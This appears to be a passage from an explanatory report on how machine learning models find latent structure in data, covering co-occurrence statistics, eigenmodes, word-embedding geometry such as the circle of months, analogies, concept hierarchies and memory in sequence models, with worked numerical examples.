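# How machine learning finds hidden structure in large data sets, and how the training objective decides what it finds

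## What it means to find structure in data

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. A programmer supplies a data set, such as photographs, recorded speech or the text of an encyclopedia, and a procedure that adjusts the program until it fits the data. The adjusted program can then handle cases not in the data set. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) describes the basic task as finding patterns in the data with as few explicit instructions as possible.

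Many of the patterns worth finding organise the data even though no label or column records them. These patterns are called latent structure. For example, a reader could sort a box of old letters by time of year even if the dates had been torn off, because the season affects how often the writers mention frost or harvests.

Data also contain a lot of detail that nobody can learn from. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) separates the structural content of data from the random content, and contrasts animal photographs with the same photographs after their pixels have been shuffled. The shuffled photographs are full of detail, but none of it helps predict the next picture. What counts as structure or randomness also depends on what the observer knows and can compute. For example, a good pseudorandom number generator is a short, deterministic program. Its output is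 fully predictable to anyone who has the secret starting number, but looks like noise to everyone else with realistic computing power.

Limited computing power can also make more structure worth learning. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by a few fixed rules, and shapes travel across the grid although the rules never mention them. A computer with unlimited power could simulate every cell without learning the shapes. An observer with limited power does better to learn the shapes and how they move. Finzi and colleagues argue that such an observer can therefore extract more structure than anyone put into the rules.

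### How training changes a model

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, compare a parameter to a knob and give the example of a spam filter that discards an email if the number of rude words in it passes a threshold. The threshold is the filter's only parameter. A model's architecture is the number of parameters it has and how they act on the input. The neural networks behind current AI systems also consist of an architecture and parameter settings, with as many as trillions of parameters.

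A model's designers define what counts as a good setting of its parameters by choosing an objective, or loss function. This is a number that measures how badly the model's outputs fit the data, and training adjusts the parameters to make it as small as possible. The objective need not involve human labelling. For instance, a language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and the correct answer is already in the text.

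Gradient descent is the usual way to lower the objective, or loss. Serrano and colleagues compare it to hiking at night without a lamp. The walker feels for the steepest way down, takes a small step and repeats until the ground is flat. The walker's position represents the parameters, and the height represents the loss. Each step changes each parameter θ to θ − ε·dJ/dθ, where dJ/dθ is the slope of the loss J and ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

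A model with one parameter illustrates the process. Suppose the model is y = θx and the data are two points, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4. Half the sum of the squared errors is J = 2.5(θ − 2)². At θ = 0 the loss is 10 and the slope is −10, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the parameter moves to 1, where the loss is 2.5. The next step moves it to 1.5, where the loss is 0.625, and further steps bring it arbitrarily close to 2. The value 2, and so the rule "double the input", came from the data and the objective, but whoever chose the model assumed that the answer was a straight line through zero.

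With many parameters, the landscape can have many valleys. Gradient descent finds the bottom of one of them, a local minimum, which Hanada notes may not be the lowest point overall. Two training runs on the same data can therefore end in different places. A model with enough parameters can also memorise its examples, so practitioners hold back some of the data, the test set, and judge the model on that.

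### Representations and similarity

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called the input's representation or embedding, before it produces an output. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines a representation as a function that assigns such a list, a feature vector, to every input. The list can be treated as a point in space, just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix a point in a room. A representation often has hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the same geometry applies, so we can still measure how near two inputs lie to each other.

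Two common measures of how close vectors are to each other are straight-line distance and the inner product. The inner product multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when both vectors are long and point the same way. For example, if one word is at (1, 2) and another is at (2, 1), their inner product is 1×2 + 2×1 = 4, and the inner product of each with itself is 5. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) computes squared distance from inner products by adding the two self-products and subtracting twice the mutual one. Here that gives 5 + 5 − 8 = 2, the same result as the Pythagorean theorem. The two measures can rank pairs differently when some vectors are much longer than others, but not when every vector is scaled to length one, because a higher inner product then always means a shorter distance.

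Rotating the whole cloud of points changes every coordinate but leaves all the inner products and distances the same, so a single coordinate may mean nothing on its own. Claims about structure in a representation are mostly claims about the table of similarities between inputs, for example that the points fall into clumps or lie along a curve.

Large similarity tables are hard to read, but eigenmodes break them into simpler patterns. An eigenmode is a pattern of numbers, one for each item, that multiplication by the table only stretches or shrinks. The stretching factor is its eigenvalue, which measures the pattern's strength. Suppose the similarity table for two words has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying the table by the pattern (1, 1) gives (2×1 + 1×1, 1×1 + 2×1) = (3, 3), which is three times the original pattern. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1) again. The table therefore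 has two eigenmodes, a shared one with eigenvalue 3, in which the words have the same value, and a contrasting one with eigenvalue 1, in which they have opposite values.

Adding the two modes together at these strengths rebuilds the table exactly. With only the stronger mode, every entry becomes 1.5 and the two words are indistinguishable. A representation with few dimensions can hold only some of the modes. If it keeps the strongest, it preserves broad common patterns and loses fine distinctions first.

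### What counts as a discovery

In this report, a model has discovered a relation if someone can recover it from the model even though no label, rule or single training example stated it. A language model that completes "the capital of France is" after reading the full sentence thousands of times has only stored a fact. The definition depends on a person recovering the relation with some instrument, which will cause problems later. It also leaves open whether the model uses the relation.

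The months of the year are an example of structure in data. Articles about skiing tend to mention December and January together, and articles about beaches tend to mention July and August. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that how often two months appear near each other depends, to a good approximation, only on the interval between them, so December and January appear together about as often as June and July. These counts reflect a latent variable, the time of year, which also influences many other words. In the trained model, the representations of the twelve months form a circle, even if no sentence in the training text describes one. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) treats this circle as one case of a more general result about symmetry.

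### Why the data leave the choice open

The same text supports many structures, so a competent learner won't necessarily find the circle. Something besides the data must determine which one a model learns.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a small example using the numbers 0 to 18, with counting returning to 0 after 18. An unknown function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it also sends 0 to 0, assuming that it leaves every number unchanged. But the function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits the three observations just as well, since the product is zero at each of them, and it sends 0 to 9. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit, about 288 quintillion, and equal numbers of them send 0 to each of the nineteen possible values.

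People favour the simpler formula because of a preference they already had, and counting functions does not support that choice. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the straight lines on this clock form a family of 361 functions, and that the cubics beginning x³ − 4x², which include the rival, form a family of the same size. Past success cannot justify the preference from scratch either, because working out which preferences will keep succeeding is another learning problem with the same gap between seen and unseen cases.

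The arithmetic is correct, but it counts all 288 quintillion functions equally, and there is no reason to think they are equally likely in practice. Learning clearly works much of the time. The arithmetic supports only the narrower conclusion that a preference for some functions over others has to come from somewhere other than the data. Ebtekar and colleagues would prefer functions that short programs can compute, with "short" measured relative to the information already available.

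Infinitely many models fit the data, however much of it scientists collect (*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, 2025). Philosophers of science call this general problem underdetermination. Machine learning researchers usually discuss it in terms of inductive bias, a learner's tendency to favor certain answers when the data leave several open. In 1980 Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025). Bias in this sense does not imply unfairness.

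The objective is one such basis. Suppose someone's last five journeys to work took 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60 minutes, and a model with one parameter must summarize them. If the objective is to minimize the sum of squared errors, the best value is the mean, 20 minutes. If it is to minimize the sum of absolute errors, the best value is the median, 10 minutes. The data and the model are the same in both cases. The mean is a time that no journey took, and the median is the usual time but ignores the 60-minute journey. The right choice between them depends on how the number will be used.

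What a model learns depends on more than its objective. Shi and colleagues describe the conditions of learning as the data distribution, the number of training samples, the class of models, the objective and the training procedure, and any of these can change the result. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains why no method can separate the underlying causes of arbitrary data without supervision or inductive biases. The causes are not identifiable from the data alone. Researchers have asked which objectives are suited to learning good representations since at least 2012, when the question appeared in the introduction to the review *Representation Learning*.

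### Four sources of false structure

If part of what a model finds comes from outside the data, some of it may have nothing to do with the thing under study. Such apparent structure is an artefact, and it can come from chance, data collection, training or analysis.

Chance produces patterns in any finite sample. Spotify's *Shuffle* (2025) reports that users often noticed patterns and repeats in the music service's shuffle mode, although the order had been mathematically random for five years. It compares this to a fair coin landing heads five times in a row, which feels rigged. In a hundred tosses of a fair coin, a run of at least five heads turns up about 80% of the time. The more widely one searches, the more chance patterns one finds. Hanada calculates that a fair coin gives 17 heads in 20 tosses only about 0.1% of the time. But if a thousand people each toss a fair coin twenty times,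 about one of them should get that result, and a large data set offers far more than a thousand places to look. The remedy is to check for the pattern in fresh data, because a pattern that arose by chance is unlikely to appear again.

New data won't expose a misleading pattern if they come from the same skewed process. In Hanada's example, most of the photographs of Siberian huskies in a collection were taken in snow, so a model trained to tell dogs from cats may learn the pattern "snow means dog". The pattern is real in the collection, and it will pass a test on photographs held back from the same collection, because those dogs are standing in snow too. But it fails on a husky in a living room or a cat in a snowy garden. The fault lies in how the data were collected, and the data set itself may contain no sign of it.

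Training can impose a pattern on data through the architecture or the objective. A stone dropped from a tower has fallen roughly 5 metres after one second, 20 after two, 45 after three and 80 after four. The straight line that best fits these points and the moment of release, by squared error, has the stone falling at a steady 20 metres per second from 10 metres above its actual release point. The steady speed comes from the model, because a straight line cannot represent acceleration. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) notes of a similar case, y = x², that more data will not fix the mismatch. Loss functions and the algorithms that adjust the parameters also carry assumptions, whose effects are harder to see than those of a straight line.

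Finally, the structure may be absent from the model and come only from the tool used to analyze it. The Mercator map of 1569, a familiar example, shows countries near the poles at two to 14 times their true size, according to allAfrica's *New World Map Makes Africa Look Bigger* (2026). Greenland looks about as big as Africa but is 14 times smaller (Shendruk, 2026, *The UN challenges five centuries of cartography*). The map distorts area so that any straight line on it is a constant compass bearing, which is what a sailor needs. A flat picture of a model's representations involves a similar tradeoff because it squeezes hundreds of dimensions into two. A viewer who does not know which relations the method preserves can easily mistake a distortion for structure in the model.

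## From co-occurrence counts to geometric structure

The circle of months comes from a simple statistic, how often two words appear near each other. A program can count this by sliding a window along a text and adding one to a pair's total each time both words fall inside the window. Karkada and colleagues counted pairs in the English Wikipedia of November 2023, about 2.7 billion words after cleaning. They kept the 25,000 most frequent words, counted pairs up to 16 words apart and gave closer pairs more weight.

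Raw totals mostly show which words are common, since "the" appears near almost everything. The difference from chance is more useful. Let Pᵢⱼ be the share of all counted pairs that consists of words i and j, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be the shares of the two words taken singly. If the words came in random order, the pair's share would be PᵢPⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M is a table with a row and a column for every word, and its entry for words i and j is

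M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Each entry is a word pair's observed share minus the share expected by chance, divided by the average of the two shares. Suppose two words each make up one hundredth of a text, so the pair's expected share is 1 in 10,000. If its observed share is 3 in 10,000, the entry is (3 − 1) / ½(3 + 1) = 1. A pair that appears exactly as often as expected has an entry of 0, and a pair that never appears has an entry of −2. No entry can exceed 2.

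Linguists have long used a similar measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ). PMI and M are nearly equal for pairs that co-occur about as often as they would by chance, because PMI equals M + M³/12 plus smaller terms. They differ most for pairs that never co-occur, where M is −2 and PMI is minus infinity.

### How training stores the matrix

Word2vec, a method from 2013, gives each word a vector, which is a short list of numbers that are random at first. It then adjusts the vectors using a text and an objective that contains no information about what the words mean. When two words occur together in the text, it raises the inner product of their vectors. It also draws pairs of words at random and lowers the inner product of their vectors.

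*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) replaces the word2vec loss with an approximation that holds while the word vectors are short, and weights the word pairs so that very common words do not dominate. The loss then reduces to the squared difference between M and the table of the vectors' inner products, plus a constant, so training adjusts the vectors to make their inner products match M.

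Word vectors of a few hundred numbers can represent only some of M's eigenmodes. By a standard theorem of linear algebra, the best approximation keeps those with the largest eigenvalues. A word's coordinate along each mode is its value in the eigenmode times the square root of the eigenvalue. The inner product of two word vectors multiplies their coordinates along each mode, so the two square roots multiply to give the full eigenvalue.

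To test whether the approximations mattered, the team trained on two billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 numbers per word. On a standard test of word analogies, ordinary word2vec scored 68.0%, while vectors computed directly from the eigenmodes of M, without training, scored 66.3%. The same computation on the PMI matrix scored only 8.4%, because the huge negative entries for pairs of words that rarely occur together use up most of the available dimensions. So nearly all of word2vec's performance on this test can be reproduced directly from the co-occurrence counts, if they are put in the right form. The team did not test state-of-the-art model sizes and has no general solution for other ways of weighting the pairs.

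### Four seasons make a square

A table small enough to work through by hand shows how counts turn into a shape. Suppose the names of the four seasons co-occur as follows.

| Pair | How often, relative to chance | M | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A season with itself | 3.00 times | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| Neighbouring seasons | 1.22 times | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Opposite seasons | 0.54 times | −0.6 | −0.62 |

With the seasons ordered winter, spring, summer, autumn, the row for winter is (1, 0.2, −0.6, 0.2). Each later row shifts the previous one a place to the right and moves its last number to the front.

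The pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) contrasts winter with summer. Multiplying the table by it gives 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 for winter, 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 for spring, −1.6 for summer and 0 for autumn. The result is 1.6 times the original pattern, so the pattern is an eigenmode with eigenvalue 1.6. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1), which contrasts spring with autumn, has the same eigenvalue. The constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 1 + 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 0, so it contributes nothing to the table.

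The constant mode moves all four seasons by the same amount, so subtracting the average position (centring) removes it and leaves the two contrasts. Scaled to length one, the winter–summer pattern has entries of 0.707 and −0.707, and multiplying by √1.6 gives 0.894 and −0.894. The seasons therefore lie at the corners of a square in calendar order, with winter at (0.894, 0), spring at (0, 0.894), summer at (−0.894, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.894).

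In the square, the inner product is 0.8 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbours and −0.8 for opposites. Adding the constant mode's 0.2 to each recovers the original values of 1, 0.2 and −0.6, so no information has been lost.

### Months, years and maps

The square is regular because each entry depends only on how far apart two seasons are. Mathematicians call this translation symmetry, because moving every season forward by one leaves the table unchanged. Karkada and colleagues' 2026 paper proves that the eigenmodes of any such table are waves if the words are equally spaced around a loop. The waves come in pairs, a cosine and a sine. For the twelve months, the slowest pair completes one cycle a year and places the months on a circle. The next pair completes two cycles a year, the next three, and so on.

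The circle is prominent because the waves with the fewest cycles per year are the strongest. In the Wikipedia counts, the association between months falls off roughly exponentially with the interval between them. Karkada and colleagues calculate that, with this kind of decay, the wave with n cycles a year has an amplitude proportional to √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)), where σ is the distance over which the association fades and the whole year has length 2. If σ is 1, or six months, the first three amplitudes are in the ratio 0.43 to 0.22 to 0.15. A plot of the two strongest dimensions therefore shows a circle, and adding a third dimension bends it into a saddle.

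Years form a line rather than a cycle, so their waves have two free ends. The strongest modes give an open, horseshoe-shaped curve, and weaker modes add ripples that help to tell neighbouring years apart. The team trained a linear probe, a small model that predicts a property from a weighted sum of another model's representations, to recover the date from the word vectors of years since 1900. As the probe used more modes, its error on the years used to fit it fell at about the predicted rate. Places on a map vary in two directions, and the strongest modes for the 48 contiguous US states change gradually across the country.

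The team used the counts to estimate how quickly association fades, calculated the resulting shapes, and compared them with actual representations in word vectors built from Wikipedia and in the internal activity of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters. The general shapes and the order of the waves agree well, but the overall sizes do not. The team attributes this mismatch to M having about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, which violates the theory's simplest assumption. Principal component analysis, the usual method for finding the directions in which a cloud of points varies most, can produce waves from many kinds of smooth data, so the waves alone would be weak evidence. The counts also predict the waves' relative strengths, which is stronger evidence.

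Some of the mismatches have identifiable causes. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, because so many Wikipedia articles discuss them that those years are not interchangeable with others. In Gemma, 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar representations because the model processes years digit by digit. Gemma's strongest pattern for the states reflected whether a name had two words, as in New York or West Virginia, and the team left that pattern out of its comparison.

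*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* repeats the month analysis on a much smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. It measures agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the four leading dimensions, the predicted and actual positions of the months had an average similarity of 0.96. Shuffling the month names gave a null baseline of 0.35, the score to expect when there is nothing to find.

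### Why the circle survives missing counts

Surprisingly, the circle in the 2026 paper does not depend on the counts that seem to define it. Karkada and colleagues set every entry of M between two months to 0, the value for chance, and left the rest of the table unchanged. The abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but deleting those sentences would also have changed the months' counts with other words and pushed the month–month entries below chance. With the altered table and 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products came close to the original counts. The team left out "May" when finding the main directions because the word has another meaning.

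The rest of the vocabulary can supply the missing information, since words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season. In the four-season example, we can add "ski", "blossom", "beach" and "harvest" to the table, giving each exactly the same entries as its season, so that "ski" has 1 with winter, 0.2 with spring and −0.6 with summer. We then set all sixteen entries between season names to 0. The two strongest modes of the new table both have eigenvalue 2.59, and in these modes the season names still lie at the corners of a square, with coordinates of ±0.60 instead of ±0.894. With ten such words for each season, the coordinates are ±0.82.

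"Winter" must be near "ski" and far from "beach" to reproduce the remaining counts, and the helper words' counts with each other already arrange those words in a ring. A model with enough dimensions could also record that the season names never co-occur more often than chance, but that fact lies in weaker modes, which a small model omits. More generally, the eigenvalue of a seasonal pattern grows with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion always affects the same 144 entries, so in a large vocabulary the damage is too small to disturb the strong modes.

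A further test supports this explanation. The team built a table from only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without the month–month counts, and recovered the order of the months. When they replaced the seasonal words with the numbers from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, they lost the order. The team had picked the seasonal words by their similarity to the months, which makes the first result less surprising, but the second result shows that the method does not work with every set of extra words.

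So thousands of sentences about other things can place December next to January, provided that those things depend on the same latent variable.

### Yes-or-no attributes and analogies

Time of year is continuous, but many properties of words are closer to binary, such as male or female, singular or plural, and royal or not. These properties produce a different shape. In the best-known example, the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen".

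Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) explain this in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* with a model in which every word is a list of yes-or-no attributes. Each attribute independently raises or lowers the chance that two words appear together. These effects multiply, and PMI is a logarithm, so the PMI of two words is a sum with one term for each attribute.

Suppose the score for any two of the words "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" is the sum of ±0.4 for royalty and ±0.1 for gender, with a plus sign where the words match and a minus sign where they differ. Then king–queen has a score of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, king–man has −0.3 and king–woman has −0.5. The royalty pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) is an eigenmode with eigenvalue 1.6, and the gender pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) is an eigenmode with eigenvalue 0.4. The square-root rule puts "king" at (0.63, 0.32), "queen" at (0.63, −0.32),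 "man" at (−0.63, 0.32) and "woman" at (−0.63, −0.32). These points form a rectangle, so king − man + woman gives exactly the position of "queen". An embedding with only one dimension would keep only the royalty pattern, and "king" and "queen" would be at the same point.

The logarithm matters because the plain ratio Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ leaves the effects of the attributes multiplied together. The table of ratios then has extra modes for combinations of attributes, which distort the rectangle as the number of dimensions grows. Korchinski and colleagues compared the two versions on Wikipedia, using a benchmark of 19,544 analogies such as "hand is to hands as rat is to rats". The logarithmic version, with a small correction for word pairs that never occur together, did better than the plain ratio, and its accuracy levelled off as they added dimensions.

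Like the circle, the rectangle remains when its most obvious evidence is removed. In a 2020 study, researchers removed every sentence containing both words of a relevant pair, such as "king" and "queen", from the text, and could still use the vectors to complete the analogies. In the model, every other word with a gender or royal attribute helps determine the same two modes. The analogies also still worked when Korchinski and colleagues added random noise to the simulated counts and kept only 15% of the possible words.

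Real attributes are not fully independent, and word2vec scores 68%, failing about a third of analogies. The test is also fairly lenient, because an answer counts as correct if the right word is the nearest in the vocabulary, however far away it is.

### Chords and stars

The months and the analogies suggest a more general rule, that the symmetry of the counts determines the shape of the embeddings. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* proves a version of this rule for many kinds of symmetry. A group is a set of moves that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a clock face by whole hours. If every move in a group leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged, the theory of that group gives the possible eigenmodes in advance, and the data determine only the strength of each one.

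Music provides a test with a richer symmetry group. There are 24 major and minor triads, the basic three-note chords of Western harmony. Transposition shifts a chord up or down, and inversion turns it upside down, which exchanges major and minor. The study counted which chords appear near each other in 371 chorales by Bach. Averaging the table entries that should be equal under these moves preserved 82% of the variation, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords captured nearly as much. The leading plane of the resulting vectors shows two interleaved rings, one of major chords and one of minor chords, each in the order of the circle of fifths. Predicted and actual positions had a cosine similarity of 0.98. This geometry provably follows from symmetry in the counts, so the empirical finding is that Bach's chord counts are so nearly symmetrical. A small transformer trained on chord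 sequences also showed the rings, with a similarity of 0.91, although the proof does not cover it.

Spherical harmonics are the counterparts of waves on a sphere. The three simplest give a point's ordinary coordinates, and the others vary more finely across the surface. Earlier researchers had found that language models represent 188 stars and constellations at positions on a sphere that match their places in the sky. The 2026 study reanalysed those data and found the finer harmonics too, in the expected order, in five of seven models. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the positions matched the sky with an average similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled names.

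The evidence linking this sphere to co-occurrence is weaker than for the months or chords, because nobody counted word pairs in the models' training data. The study instead used counts from four stargazing guides totaling 131,000 words and found a similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled names. It had chosen those guides from 24 astronomy books because their counts correlated with positions in the sky, so some agreement was guaranteed. The 17-million-word Wikipedia sample showed almost no such correlation. If the co-occurrence explanation is correct, the sphere depends on books that tour the sky region by region.

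### Strong patterns come first

Eigenvalues determine which patterns fit into a model, and they also influence when the model learns them. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies deep linear networks, in which every layer just multiplies its input by a table of adjustable numbers. Two such layers can't compute anything that one layer couldn't, but they learn differently.

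In their example, the network receives the name of an item (canary, salmon, oak or rose) and must predict its properties, such as whether it can move, fly or swim and whether it has bark or petals. The table linking items to properties splits into modes much as M does. Each mode pairs a pattern across the items with a pattern across the properties, and the singular value s measures the mode's strength. The mode that separates animals from plants is stronger than those that separate birds from fish or flowers from trees, because it accounts for more of the data.

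If a is how much of a mode the network has learned so far, then a grows at the rate 2a(s − a)/τ, where τ is a time constant set by the learning rate and the number of examples. The factor a makes growth slow at first, and the factor s − a slows it again near the end. The learning curve is therefore S-shaped: a long flat stretch, a quick rise and another flat stretch. Starting from a small value ε, the mode comes within ε of its full strength in a time of about

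(τ/s) · ln(s/ε)

With ε = 0.01, a mode of strength 4 takes 1.5τ and a mode of strength 1 takes 4.6τ. When the stronger mode is complete, the weaker one has reached only 0.17.

Depth causes this separation. A mode's learned strength is the product of a number in one layer and a number in the other, and each number changes at a rate proportional to the other. A strong mode therefore grows faster early on, and its growth accelerates. In a single-layer network, every mode completes the same fraction of its growth in the same time, whatever its strength.

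If training stops after a network has learned the animal–plant contrast but before it has learned the bird–fish one, the network treats canary and salmon alike and therefore predicts that a salmon can fly to some extent. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to the confident false beliefs that children can hold between stages of development. The analogy is about the course of learning and does not show that children's brains work like linear networks.

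Word vectors follow nearly the same law, because their inner products also multiply learned numbers together. In 2025, Karkada and colleagues derived a learning time of (1/λ) · ln(λ/s₀²) for a mode with eigenvalue λ that begins at size s₀. Training on Wikipedia matched the predicted sequence well. The words closest to the strongest mode were personal names such as Jones and Scott, which are common in biographies. The words for the next modes concerned government, then geography. By the hundredth mode, the associated words had no obvious theme. In this theory, ending training early has the same effect as giving the vectors fewer dimensions, because both keep the strong modes and drop the weak ones.

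### Broad categories before fine ones

When concepts form a hierarchy, the strong modes correspond to the broad categories. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) used WordNet, a database that records, for example, that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. They measured the distance between two words as the number of steps between them in this hierarchy. On average, M fell roughly exponentially with distance, so "tree" appears with "plant" more than with "organism".

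For a tree in which every branch splits in two, they proved that the leading modes follow the splits from the top down. Consider seven words, with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. Nava and Wyart fitted the curve 1.967 · e^(−1.235d) to the association between organism words at distance d. This gives the strongest mode an eigenvalue of about 3.5. That mode has the same sign for all seven words, so it does little to distinguish the branches. The contrast between the plant and animal sides has an eigenvalue of 2.7, and the flower–tree and bird–fish contrasts each have an eigenvalue of 1.8. A model with two dimensions can therefore separate plants from animals but not birds from fish, and two more dimensions add the finer distinctions.

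The split between plants and animals is stronger than the split between birds and fish because more words contribute to it. "Flower", "tree" and "plant" all differ from "bird", "fish" and "animal" in the same way, and their counts reinforce one another, while only "bird" and "fish" contribute to the narrower split.

Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on many fifteen-word trees drawn from WordNet, using 2,048-dimensional word vectors and the output vectors of the language model Gemma 2B. They compared the spaces spanned by the leading predicted and actual modes, since modes of equal strength can mix freely. Both kinds of vector matched the prediction clearly better than when the words were shuffled.

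Nava and Wyart built vectors purely from their fitted co-occurrence curve and found nearly the same right angles that appear in language models, where the difference between "bird" and "animal" is at right angles to "animal". Other researchers had proposed that language models use this arrangement because it lets them change the kind of animal without affecting whether it is an animal at all. The arrangement may still be useful to the model, but its presence is no evidence that usefulness produced it. Nava and Wyart's test covered words with one clear meaning in trees with two-way splits, and most of the vocabulary is less tidy.

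Adding dimensions does not always make a relation clearer. In 2025, Karkada and colleagues examined how consistently word pairs such as "went" and "going" differ by the same vector. As they added dimensions, the shared difference at first stood out more against the variation between pairs. Later dimensions mostly added noise, so the shared difference stood out less. Accuracy on the analogy test sometimes stayed high because the extra dimensions also moved wrong answers further away.

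### What pair counts leave out

A table of pairs can miss a perfectly regular pattern among three words. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of sentence: one contains the words A and B, one contains A and C, one contains B and C, and one contains none of them. Each word appears in half the sentences, and each pair appears in a quarter, as it would if the words occurred independently. All the entries of M between different words are therefore 0. Yet anyone who knows whether A and B are present can always tell whether C is. Adding dimensions would not recover the pattern, because the table does not contain it.

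Pair counts also give each spelling a single vector. The vector for "may" mixes the month with the verb, so it sits off the circle of months. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma the bare word "May", the distortion remained through every layer. When they gave it "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded from layer to layer. The theory of word vectors has no counterpart to this fading, because it gives a word the same vector in every sentence.

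It is still unclear how much language models learn beyond pair counts. They combine words through attention, a mechanism that sets how much each position in a text draws on the others. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that attention, averaged over a large body of text, correlates strongly with co-occurrence. This would help explain why the geometry of pair counts also appears in models that do much more than count pairs.

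*World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested fixed word vectors on tasks that other researchers had used to argue that language models contain internal maps and timelines. The fixed vectors could predict the coordinates of places and the years in which historical figures died. Language models did better on several tasks, sometimes by a wide margin, but mainly because they put people in the right century and places in the right country. They were not much better at ordering people within a century or places within a country. Much of their remaining advantage came from identifying which person or place a name referred to. Fixed vectors for Wikipedia entries, each of which covers a single person or place, matched the language model Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on years of death.

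For models that predict the next word, the natural replacement for M is a table with a row for every word and a column for every context, where a context is the whole preceding text. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) analyses a table that records only whether a word ever follows a context. In its small example, where the contexts are phrases such as "The organism that grows roots is", the strongest mode separates plants from animals and later modes separate finer categories. The network again learns strong modes first. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) derives a related result about distance: two words have nearby vectors when, according to the model, they occur in similar whole contexts. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) examines the harder case, in which next-word prediction produces meaningful geometry without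 co-occurrence statistics to drive it. Transformers that have memorised a graph's connections one at a time also develop a geometry resembling the graph's strongest eigenmodes.

The larger table includes information that pair counts omit, such as word order and patterns among three or more words. But Zhao and Thrampoulidis assume that a network can give every context whatever vector suits it best, whereas a real network has to compute that vector from the words in the context. Most long contexts also occur only once in any collection of text, so their columns contain a single entry and show little about how one context relates to another.

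## Combining facts scattered across a training set

If one document lists Ben as Ann's father and another lists Clara as Ben's mother, then Clara is Ann's grandmother, although neither document mentions it. A model trained on both might store the two facts and never combine them. Whether it combines them depends partly on how it stores them.

### Two ways to store the same pairs

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, study this question with graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). They distinguish associative from geometric memory. An associative memory is a lookup table in which each node u has an arbitrary vector Φ(u) that serves only as a key, and a separate matrix W records which nodes are linked. The score for nodes u and v is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), which is high only if the training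 data contained that pair. In its simplest form, a geometric memory has no separate matrix. The score is the inner product Φ(u)·Φ(v), so the vectors have to record the links, and nodes a few links apart end up closer together than nodes many links apart.

A chain of five nodes, A–B–C–D–E, shows how links alone can give distances. The data contain only the four linked pairs, so a lookup table scores both A–C and A–E zero. Suppose we instead place the nodes at random on a line and repeatedly move each node towards each node it is linked to, by a quarter of the gap between them. Most arrangements change shape, but the arrangement (1, 0.62, 0, −0.62, −1) only shrinks, to 90% of its size each round, so it is an eigenmode of this process. The other eigenmodes shrink to 65% or less each round, apart from the one that puts all five nodes in the same spot. After ten rounds, 37% of the ordered arrangement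 remains, compared with about 1% of the next slowest to shrink. If we centre the result and scale it back up, we almost always get the chain in its correct order.

In this arrangement A is 0.38 from B, 1 from C, 1.62 from D and 2 from E. The distances rank all ten pairs by the number of links between them, including the six pairs that never occurred in the data. Gradient descent is a different procedure, but it favours the same patterns in simple models.

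### Finding the first step of a path

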